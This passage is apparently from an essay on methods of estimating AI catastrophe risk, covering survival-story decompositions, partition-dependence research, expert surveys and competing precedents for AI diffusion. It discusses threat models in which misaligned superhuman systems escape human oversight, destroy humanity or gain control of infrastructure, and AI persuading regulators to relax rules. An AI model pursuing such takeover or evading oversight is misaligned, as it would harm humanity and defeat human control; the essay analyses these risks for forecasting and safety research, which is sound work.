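Cappelen and colleagues see a serious obstacle to each of their four survival stories. Scientific barriers ("technical plateau") would have to hold for thousands of years, despite the money and talent going into AI. A worldwide ban ("cultural plateau") would have to last even though anyone who broke it could gain a great deal. Systems with harmless goals ("alignment") would still compete with people for resources. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems ("oversight") depends on fallible operators and shutdown switches, whose small risks of failure add up over time.

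The paper compares the situation to tossing four coins, one at a time, each with its own bias. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, so doom requires four tails. The paper then uses illustrative figures to calculate the probability of doom for five imaginary forecasters. Each story's chance of success assumes that the earlier ones have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
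|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist considers each story nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and the pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times as high as the optimist's. The paper mistakenly describes this as the ratio of their chances of survival, which differ only by a factor of about three. For a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, the paper reports a probability of doom between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%.

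Doom here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people fairly free in their personal lives.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk of doom is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the risk of doom to 5%, they must then give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75%. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a strong commitment, given the obstacles. But that figure holds only if nothing else could save humanity. If, for illustration, some unlisted development had a 20% chance of saving humanity after all four stories had failed, alignment and oversight would need a combined chance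 of only about 69%.

### Bounds from both sides

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, wrote a commentary on the paper about this weakness. His main example is a "multipolar" world with many superhuman AI systems, where none of them can take over because the others would stop it. The systems keep getting more powerful, so neither plateau applies. Many or all of them have goals that conflict with human goals, so alignment doesn't apply either. Cappelen and colleagues had classed such a standoff as a limiting case of oversight, but Dung points out that humans might have no control over some of these systems. He suggests that a similar reason may explain why no one has wiped out humanity. No single person has the power to kill everyone, and a large group that wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

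Dung argues that, because of such omissions, a survival-story estimate gives an upper bound on the risk, while the traditional approach, which starts from routes to disaster, gives a lower bound. He recommends using both, since the true probability should then lie between the two results even if both lists have gaps. If a forecaster's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

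He also sees a practical advantage in setting an upper and a lower bound. To get an exact answer from a single list, a forecaster has to make its entries general enough to cover everything, and general claims are probably harder to assess than concrete scenarios. With two bounds, the forecaster can use concrete scenarios and narrow the range by adding more.

### Why a residual category doesn't fill the gap

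Cappelen and colleagues suggested a residual category, "other survival stories", which would make the list complete by definition. Dung replies that a scenario affects the estimate only if the forecaster thought about it when choosing the numbers. If nobody considered the standoff between AI systems, the estimate will be too high whether the standoff officially belongs under oversight, under "other" or nowhere. Forecasters also can't sensibly estimate the chance of "other" when it is defined only as whatever they haven't thought of.

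The car experiments support him. Every shortened tree had a residual category, but the students gave it far too little compared with what their classmates had assigned to the missing branches.

In *What are the odds?*, another commentary on the paper, Marco Grossi (2025) treats the problem as "state-space uncertainty", or uncertainty about what the relevant possibilities are. He gives two examples of how hard it is to foresee what a technology will do. Engineers first developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. The uses of future AI systems and the protections humanity will need may be just as hard to foresee.

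Grossi imagines a forecaster who knows nothing and gives every story a 50% chance. Adding a residual category at 50% cuts the chance of doom from 6.25% to 3.125%. If the forecaster then learns that the residual category contains four equally plausible stories and gives each 50%, the chance of doom falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the residual category a number or a range.

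The last step in his example comes from the habit of answering 50%, which also pushes the product of n probabilities towards 1 in 2ⁿ. Someone who believed there was a 50% chance of rescue by something unlisted shouldn't become more hopeful on learning that the "something" has four parts. They would give each part about 16% to keep the total at 50%. Grossi is still right that the forecaster has no basis for the original 50%.

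In some fields, forecasters can use past failures to estimate the risk from causes missing from their list. Slovic and colleagues reported that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled. That rate includes failures from causes that no engineer had listed, so engineers can compare it with the total from a fault tree. AI forecasters have no such failure rate to compare with their own totals.

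Forecasters can at least show how much the risk depends on unlisted stories. Suppose the listed stories leave a 6.25% chance of doom. If something unlisted has a 10% chance of saving humanity after all of them fail, the risk is 5.6%, and if the chance is 50%, the risk is 3.1%. Cutting the risk by a factor of ten would require a 90% chance. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate that a missing survival story has to be quite likely before it changes the answer much. Grossi adds that unlisted stories may affect the listed ones in ways nobody can foresee, so a forecaster can't assume that the other probabilities would stay the same.

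### The party guest

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They compared it to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate the chance of each. Your friend might also stay away for a reason you didn't list, so you will tend to overestimate the chance that they come. But you probably won't be far off, because you understand fairly well why people skip parties.

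That understanding comes from experience with many parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. An incomplete list misled even the mechanics, who had seen plenty of cars that wouldn't start. But the researchers had deliberately removed major branches from the tree, while Cappelen and colleagues were trying to include every main route to survival, so the experiments give no reason to think that Cappelen and colleagues' list has a gap as large. The experiments do suggest that their sense of having covered most possibilities is weak evidence that they have.

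In the reply, the authors also agree to add multipolar outcomes as a fifth survival story. In their version, AI systems that share human goals restrain the ones that don't. They link this to scalable oversight, which is research on using weaker AI systems to control stronger ones. But Dung allowed that all the systems in his standoff might be misaligned, so a forecaster who pictured the fifth story as the reply describes it could still overlook the scenario that led the authors to add it.

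It is also hard to say how much the fifth story should reduce the estimate. The reply offers a simple model. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a superintelligent system has a 60% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 60% chance of survival. If there are many, about 60% of them will be aligned, and if they bargain with one another, humanity survives with roughly 60% of the resources. A cautious person would prefer that to a 60% chance of having everything.

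Cappelen and colleagues then give reasons to doubt the model. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making a system safe can reduce its abilities. They leave open whether one superintelligence or many would be safer.

### When the upper bound is too low

Dung shows that leaving out survival stories raises an estimate of doom. The estimate could still be below the true probability, because the method multiplies four failure probabilities and the forecaster may have set them too low.

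Suppose each of the four stories has a 90% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, and an unlisted story then has a 20% chance of saving humanity. The true probability of doom is 0.9⁴ × 0.8, or about 52%. A forecaster who gives each story a 50% chance in order to seem uncertain will report an "upper bound" of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Much smaller errors can have the same effect. If the forecaster estimates each failure probability a tenth too low, at 81% instead of 90%, their product is 34% too low. That product is then an upper bound only if there is at least a 34% chance that humanity survives through an unlisted story.

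The car experiments suggest one way this could happen. When branches were missing, students assigned more probability to the ones they could see. Their numbers had to add up to 100, while a forecaster's probabilities for survival stories don't have to. But a forecaster who already feels fairly sure that humanity will survive, and has only four stories to explain why, may assign those four too much probability. Their total would then include some of the probability that belongs to unlisted stories, so the estimate of risk may not be too high.

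Overly moderate probabilities do less harm when the result is meant as a lower bound. If Carlsmith's premises deserve higher probabilities than he gave them, his 5% is still below the true probability, though less informative. It would stop being a lower bound if he had set probabilities too high, for example by giving 40% to a premise that is almost certainly false.

Dung's consistency test can catch some of these errors. For example, a forecaster might give each of Carlsmith's six premises 80% and each of the four survival stories 50%. Both sets of answers sound moderate, but the premises imply a risk of at least 26% and the survival stories imply a risk of at most 6.25%. The forecaster would then know that something is wrong, but not which numbers to change. A forecaster learns much less from passing the test, because a lower bound of 1% and an upper bound of 60% are consistent with almost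 any view.

The test also requires both estimates to concern the same outcome. Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%, but the two don't conflict, because the 6.25% is only an illustration and humanity could permanently lose power to AI in a way that Cappelen and colleagues would still count as survival.

A forecaster can also overlook disasters within a survival story. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledged, in reply to another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, that a race to build AI might lead to nuclear war between the United States and China before anyone had built powerful systems. A forecaster estimating the chance of a technical plateau could easily count that future as safe. Cappelen and colleagues also say that their definition of a technical plateau excludes a case in which fairly weak AI systems drive humanity extinct over hundreds of years,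 but the forecaster still has to think of that case. Dung made the same point about survival stories, but overlooking a disaster makes the risk look too low.

Grossi gives a further reason to suspect that 6.25% is too low. He accepts the multiplication but questions whether a forecaster with no other information should give oversight a 50% chance once alignment has failed. The best way to supervise powerful AI may well be to use other AI, which won't work if that AI is misaligned too. If half of oversight's chance of success comes from such methods, the failure of alignment reduces that chance from 50% to 25%, and the probability of doom rises to 9.375%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of half. He then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on the research. If the three kinds are equally likely, only a third of the original 50% remains once both the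 ban and alignment have failed, and the probability of doom is 10.4%. The size of these increases depends on how many kinds of oversight he counts and on treating them as equally likely, so his argument that the probability is above 6.25% is more convincing than his specific figures.

Trying to bring about one survival story can also make another less likely. Grossi imagines that an AI accident frightens governments into cutting research funds, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then have only outdated methods for controlling it. He suggests that something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents held back research that could have produced safer reactors. A forecaster who ignored how a failed ban might reduce the chance of successful oversight would underestimate the chance of doom, even with every survival story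 on the list.

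## How the categories offered change the probabilities people give

Even a complete list can distort a forecast, because the probabilities people give depend partly on how many categories they see. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start with an equal probability for every category (the ignorance prior) and then adjust too little for what they know.

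A simple formula captures the idea. Let n be the number of categories, and let p* be the probability a person would give to one of them if the number had no influence. The weight on equal shares is λ, which lies between 0 and 1. The person's answer is then:

p = λ/n + (1 − λ)p*

Suppose someone's unbiased estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is 10%, and λ is 0.4 (both numbers are invented). If the only categories are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they will answer 0.2 + 0.06, or 26%. If an analyst splits "no catastrophe" into four kinds of safe future, there are five categories and the answer drops to 0.08 + 0.06, or 14%, though the person has learned nothing new about AI. With ten categories the answer matches the unbiased 10%, and with twenty it is too low, at 8%. Adding categories therefore changes the bias but doesn't reliably remove it.

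Fox and Clemen's five studies found partition dependence for both separate events and continuous quantities. People who knew more about the subject showed it less, but leading experts in decision analysis, a field that specialises in drawing out other people's probabilities, also showed it. Fox and Clemen argue that it partly explains the results of the fault-tree experiments, where students who saw fewer branches assigned more delays to each.

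### The hottest day of the week

This can happen even when people don't see a list. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording brings to mind two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't) and the second brings to mind seven days, so an equal split gives Sunday 1/2 in the first case and 1/7 in the second.

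Their participants were students at American universities. In one study, 94 of them answered the Sunday question and two similar ones, about a lacrosse league and the stock market. Of those who got the wording that suggested many possibilities, 49% gave the matching equal share, compared with 19% of the others.

To test whether that wording simply makes people give lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 students how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Here, thinking about seven days should raise the answer from 1/2 to 5/7, and the average rose from 61% to 72%. They also asked 73 students about a job applicant after the students had read part of the applicant's recommendation letter. The median answer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the other wording, which had an equal share of 1/10. In a third test, 144 students chose between a sure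 $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors rose more than the other 29 stocks in the Dow Jones index. With the two-way wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% with the other wording.

These studies had small samples. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated them all in a preregistered study of 603 American adults recruited online. They updated the lacrosse question and replaced General Motors, which had left the index, with IBM. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

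| Event | Equal shares under the two wordings | Average answers in the replication | Original effect | Replication effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 1/2 and 1/7 | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.55 (first three events together) | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 1/2 and 1/7 | 27.7% and 25.1% | | 0.15 |
| IBM rises the most | 1/2 and 1/30 | 19.8% and 18.0% | | 0.08 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 1/2 and 5/7 | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
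| The applicant gets the job | 1/2 and 1/10 | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Every difference was in the predicted direction, but all were smaller than in 2003. The lacrosse result was statistically significant on one of the two main tests, and the IBM result on neither. The bet showed no effect, with 21% taking it under the two-way wording and 24% under the other. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's atlas of replications lists it as "mixed". Both descriptions are fair, because wording does change people's probabilities, but by less than the original studies suggested and not on every subject.

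The replication also gives a rough estimate of λ. If the two groups had the same underlying beliefs and each thought only of the categories their wording suggested, the average answers imply a λ of about 0.15 for the Sunday question, 0.31 for the job, 0.47 for the weekday, and less than 0.1 for lacrosse and IBM. The second assumption is doubtful, because a third of the people who got the two-way Sunday question answered within five percentage points of 1/7. They had probably thought of the seven days themselves, which would make these estimates too low. So the 0.4 in the first example is possible but somewhat high.

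In the dispute about long chains of conditional probabilities, partition dependence could explain the pull towards 50% that Soares described. Each of Carlsmith's premises is a yes-or-no question, so the equal share is 1/2. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, their product is 74%. Under the formula, a forecaster with λ at 0.15 gives each step 88%, and the product falls to 47%. With λ at 0.4, the product is 21%. When the right probabilities are below 50%, the pull makes the product too high.

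The categories offered may still influence forecasters who are told to suppose that the earlier steps have happened. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav (2004) argue that people often judge conditional probabilities by dividing the possibilities into cases, discarding those that the new information rules out, and treating the rest as equally likely. A forecaster who thinks this way about Carlsmith's fifth premise will still see two equally likely cases after accepting the first four premises, because humanity either loses control or doesn't.

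### Naming the parts of a danger

The number of categories is only part of the story, because it also matters what the categories call to mind. Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994) starts from the claim that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different answers. Each description has a certain "support", which is the strength of the evidence a person can think of for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

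P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually give an event a higher probability when its parts are named, because they think of possibilities they would have missed and give each more attention. This is called the unpacking effect. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. About nine in ten American deaths are natural, so unpacking made the estimate more accurate in this case.

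The theory also implies that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and that the total differs from 100% only when somebody divides the possibilities further. Ding and Feldman's participants judged the probability that each event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't. Their answers generally added up to about 100%, except among those who got the many-stocks wording of the IBM question. A forecaster can give two probabilities that add up to 100% and still be strongly influenced by the categories.

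Unpacking a category into named parts can also lower the probability people give it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that this happens when the named parts are unlikely. For example, people gave a lower probability to death from disease when theptions were listed as pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease than when no diseases were named. The unlikely examples presumably distracted them from heart disease and cancer.

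*Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* uses a version of support theory that allows for people who don't put much trust in their evidence. The odds a person gives are the ratio of evidence for and against the event, raised to a power k that is lower when they trust the evidence less. If the evidence favours an event by nine to one and k is 1, the person says 90%. If k is 0.5, the odds shrink to three to one and the answer is 75%, and as k approaches 0 the answer approaches 50%. Somebody who thinks all arguments about future AI are flimsy might therefore answer near 50% to almost any yes-or-no question about it.

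Both theories predict that a long list of AI dangers will usually make catastrophe look more likely, and that a long list of safeguards will make it look less likely. Suppose a forecaster has to divide 100% among Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of AI-caused mass killing and a sixth category for no such killing. With the same invented numbers as before (a p* of 10% for disaster as a whole and a λ of 0.4), the forecaster would give the five disaster categories a total of 39%. With one category for disaster and five for safe futures, the same forecaster would give disaster 13%.

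Judging the entries one at a time can distort a forecast more, because each becomes a yes-or-no question with an equal share of 1/2. If twenty dangers don't overlap and each has a true probability of 1%, the total is 20%. A λ of 0.05 would raise each answer to 3.45% and the total to 69%. If there are instead twenty safeguards, each with a 1% chance of saving humanity once the earlier ones have failed, the true probability of doom is 82%, but the same λ would lower the estimate to 50%.

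Lists of far-fetched examples are the exception. A list that begins with bizarre ways for AI to kill people may make catastrophe seem less likely than the bare phrase "AI catastrophe" does, and a list of feeble safeguards may make survival seem less likely. An analyst who wants a fair estimate has to consider which examples are listed as well as how many. All these predictions about AI are extrapolated from experiments on weather, jobs and causes of death.

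### Every task or every occupation

The closest evidence about AI comes from surveys that described nearly the same milestone in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to outdo human workers in every occupation, on both quality and cost. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both questions. It put the questions to different participants, with 1,714 answering about tasks and 774 about occupations.

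Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Each date below is when the average curve reaches 50%, not the median of people's individual dates.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates are now mainly of historical interest. The one for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, from October 2025, mentions a 2024 wave whose results were "coming soon". But the gap between the dates was more than 60 years in three successive surveys, which is unlikely to be chance.

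The direction of the gap is also surprising. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of labour should come no later than the automation of all tasks. The wording makes the gap even more surprising, because the occupations question only required that suitable machines "could be built".

The questions are not strictly equivalent, however. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 30% chance that a disaster will prevent full automation forever. Their forecast for occupations reaches 50% only when their forecast for tasks reaches 71%, which could be many years after the tasks forecast passed 50%. Respondents may also have thought that a job involves more than its separate tasks, such as deciding which of them to do.

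Question order may matter too. People asked about occupations first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it, before giving a date for all occupations. Someone who has just said that one job will last until 2100 can't consistently say that all jobs could be automated by 2050. People asked about tasks never had to name the hardest task. Support theory would predict later dates from people who have just thought of hard cases, but the survey can't separate this effect from those of the other differences between the questions. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. A better test would give both groups the same assumption about science and randomly choose who estimates dates for individual jobs first.

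The gap is therefore evidence that describing a milestone through different parts can greatly change a forecast. It is only indirect evidence of partition dependence, because both questions offered the same number of answer categories. The survey did find that the form of the answer had a large effect. Some people gave the probability of reaching a milestone by fixed dates, and others gave the dates by which that probability would reach fixed levels. For the tasks question, the first group reached a 50% probability at 34 years and the second group at 17 years.

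Grace and colleagues made a third forecast from respondents' estimates of how far their own areas of AI had come towards human level. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This is some reason to think that answers to the tasks question better reflected what researchers knew about their own work, though the hardest areas might take much longer than the median one.

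Answer formats can have even larger effects when the probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey on human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw the odds of other events as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may have mattered as much as the format, but neither gave people any information about the causes of extinction.

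A newer expert panel used a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that combines tasks and occupations, so its forecasts don't show whether the gap between the two persists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050.

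The same panel considered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%. Both figures are fairly close to a third, but partition dependence may not be the reason. The experts were predicting how many panellists would later choose each scenario as the closest match. Without a version of the question that offered two or five scenarios, we can't tell how much the number of scenarios affected their forecasts.

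### Subtracting the bias

If people's answers mix their own beliefs with equal shares, it should be possible to remove the equal shares afterwards. Clemen and Ulu (2008) propose a method for this in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. It relies on a property they call interior additivity, which concerns how answers change as an event grows to include more possibilities without becoming certain.

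Suppose a person's unbiased view is that machines able to do every task have a 10% chance of arriving before 2035, a 30% chance of arriving from 2035 to 2049 and a 60% chance of arriving later or never. These numbers are invented, and λ is again 0.4. If the person answers a separate yes-or-no question about each period, each answer is 0.6 times the unbiased probability plus 20 points (0.4 × 1/2) from the equal split between yes and no. The answers are 26%, 38% and 56%, which add up to 120%.

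Now ask about two combined periods as well. The person will say 44% for "before 2050" and 74% for "2035 or later, or never". Each of these also includes the extra 20 points, so subtracting one answer from another cancels them:

- before 2035: 44 − 38 = 6
- from 2035 to 2049: 44 − 26 = 18
- later or never: 74 − 38 = 36

The differences add up to 60. Dividing each by 60 gives 10%, 30% and 60%, which are the person's unbiased probabilities.

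The arithmetic works only if λ is the same for every question and the person thinks of each as a choice between two possibilities. Someone who keeps all three periods in mind may start from one third instead of one half. Subtraction also magnifies small errors. If the person said 46% instead of 44% for "before 2050", the corrected chance of arrival before 2035 would be 12.5% instead of 10%. Clemen and Ulu say their evidence for the method is preliminary. Even a perfect correction would recover only what the person believes, which may be wrong or leave out important possibilities.

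Asking people for ranges of probability might also let them express doubt about the categories. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) found that ranges depend on the categories too, but that some people widen them to cover the answers suggested by two conflicting ways of dividing the possibilities. The wider range at least makes the conflict visible, which a single number does not. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* addresses a further difficulty for groups, whose members may divide the possibilities differently.

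Interior additivity is of little use for a single yes-or-no premise like Carlsmith's. The method subtracts the probabilities of overlapping events, such as "before 2035" and "before 2050", but a premise has only "yes" and "no". If a forecaster believes a premise is 95% likely but says 77% because of the pull towards equal shares, they will say 23% for its opposite. The two answers still add up to 100%, so they don't reveal the bias. To detect it with this method, an analyst would first have to break the premise into several outcomes.

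## How component boundaries decide which precedents apply

The way a forecaster words a component also affects which past cases count as evidence about it. People often grant that AI is new in one respect, such as its ability to help design its own successors, but otherwise resembles earlier technologies. How much this novelty changes the forecast depends on how much the component containing it covers. If inventing better AI and getting businesses to use it are separate components, the novelty belongs to invention, and the history of electricity or the personal computer can still guide forecasts of how businesses will respond. If the only component is "AI transforms the economy by 2040", it includes the novelty, and a critic can dismiss every precedent by pointing out that electricity, for example, could not help design its own successors.

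"In one respect" therefore means little until someone divides the question into components. Two well-known accounts of AI's future, both from April 2025, divide the question so differently that they share almost no precedents.

### When a precedent still holds

Suppose component A feeds component B. A might be that developers build an AI system able to do a common office job, and B that half of all firms use it within ten years. Write P_old(B|A) for how often earlier technologies spread this widely once they worked, and P_new(B|A) for the same probability in the case of AI. The precedent carries over if:

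P_new(B|A) = P_old(B|A)

AI can differ greatly from earlier technologies in A without breaking this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of earlier inventions of this kind worked and 30% of those spread to half of all firms within ten years, so 6% of all the inventions spread that widely. If AI has a 90% chance of working and firms respond as they did before, its chance of spreading that widely is 27%, and the 30% adoption rate from earlier inventions still applies.

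A new mechanism is confined to A only if it affects B solely through A's output. Self-improving AI would meet this condition if it only gave firms better products, which they then adopted at the usual pace. But if the same systems also connected themselves to each firm's records, trained the staff and persuaded regulators to relax the rules, they would change how adoption works. If that raised P_new(B|A) to 70%, the overall probability would be 63%.

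A precedent can also fail because the description of A leaves out something important. Suppose three quarters of earlier technologies forced firms to reorganise, and 20% of those spread within ten years, compared with 60% of the rest. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 30%. If only a quarter of AI products force firms to reorganise, and each kind of product spreads at the same rate as before, the rate for AI is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 50% rather than 30%.

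The forecaster can fix this by adding "and firms needn't reorganise to use it" to A, but only a quarter of the past cases fit that description. Drawing the boundary more precisely makes the condition easier to satisfy but leaves fewer precedents. This is a version of what philosophers call the reference class problem.

### Stages of diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides AI's development and spread into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process, which may require changes to organisations, customs and laws. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, gives a code editor with built-in AI as an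 example of a product, and people making simple apps for themselves as an example of early adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods can improve suddenly, but they expect the later stages to be slow and have a precedent for each. For products, the precedent is the self-driving car. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, by driving, collecting data and driving again, but the process took over two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads.

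The main precedent for adoption and diffusion is the electrification of factories, as described by the economist Paul David. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits of electricity still hadn't appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and they could learn how to make these changes only by experiment.

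These precedents matter because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use. They say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In the notation above, they claim that anything new about AI belongs to A and that P(B|A) is unchanged.

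Narayanan and Kapoor's boundary between developing AI and using it also determines which precedents they apply to arms races. For accidents caused by civilian uses of AI, they argue that the right comparison is nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, the more common comparison. Countries didn't race to build reactors as they did weapons, because a country that built unsafe reactors would suffer most of the harm itself, and public opposition held the technology back. For races between companies, they look to steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where regulation eventually made firms pay for poor safety. They exclude military AI, which they say needs separate analysis. Without that exclusion, the component would be "countries use AI" instead of "countries use civilian AI", and the nuclear power precedent wouldn't apply.

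### Milestones in research

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, divides the same future into stages by how much of AI research AI can do. A fictional company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. In August it builds an AI that matches the best human researchers, in November one that far surpasses them, and in December artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

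In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed them up. They guess that humans alone would take 19 years to get from an AI as good as the best researchers to one that far surpasses them. But they expect AI to speed up software research 25-fold at the start of that period and 250-fold by the end, which shortens the median time to about four months.

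Precedents play only a small role under this division. AI 2027 compares its task to predicting a third world war, except that superhuman AI is "an even larger departure from past case studies". It extrapolates existing trends to the end of 2026. It expects AI's effect on AI research to start compounding after that, so the old trends stop being a good guide. Kokotajlo and Lifland do use some history. They note that game-playing AI took about a decade to overcome several serious scientific obstacles, and infer that a similar obstacle would delay human researchers by years but not decades. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

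The team concentrated on research because better algorithms can go into training the next system almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. If AI can improve algorithms, they expect the strongest feedback there. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast in August 2026 that the team gave up some plausibility for detail, although all of them saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for the takeoff to begin.

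They also use precedents for what happens after superintelligence, but not the ones Narayanan and Kapoor use. In a conversation with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent systems directing the conversion of car factories to make robots, and compares this to the wartime conversion of factories from civilian to military goods. Electrification and wartime conversion both changed factories, but electrification took decades, while wartime conversion happened within a single war. A forecaster whose component is "businesses adopt a useful technology" will think of electrification, and one whose component is "a country uses superintelligence to outproduce its rivals" will think of the war.

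### One question, two answers

Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2035, AI will be making most of the operating decisions for some large country's power grid, water supply and communications without human approval. The table splits this question both ways. All the probabilities are invented, and neither team has endorsed them.

| Decomposition | Component | Is it novel? | Precedent | Probability given the earlier components |
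|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of diffusion | AI methods are good enough by 2030 | Yes | Recent trends in AI performance | 80% |
| | Companies turn them into reliable products | No | Self-driving cars | 40% |
| | Operators adopt them and stop approving their decisions | No | Electrification of factories | 10% |
| | **Result** | | | **3.2%** |
| Research milestones | A superhuman coder exists by 2030 | Yes | Recent trends in AI performance | 80% |
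| | It leads to superintelligence by 2033 | Yes | Almost none | 50% |
| | A government puts superintelligence in charge | Partly | Wartime conversion of factories | 60% |
| | **Result** | | | **24%** |

Most of the gap comes from the precedent used for the last component. Both versions have three components and begin with 80%, so the number of steps and views about the next few years don't explain it. When the question is divided by research milestones, the result drops from 24% to 4% if the forecaster expects governments to behave like factory owners facing electrification and lowers the last component to 10%. When it is divided by stages of diffusion, the result rises from 3.2% to 19.2% if the forecaster expects grid operators to behave like wartime manufacturers and raises the last component to 60%.

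A coherent forecaster estimating whether operators will stop approving AI's decisions would raise the 10% to account for the possibility that superintelligence exists by then. An ordinary forecaster gets no reminder to do this from the component's wording. Similarly, someone who splits the question by research milestones may forget that a careless government could give ordinary AI control of its power grid.

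### How each side answers the other

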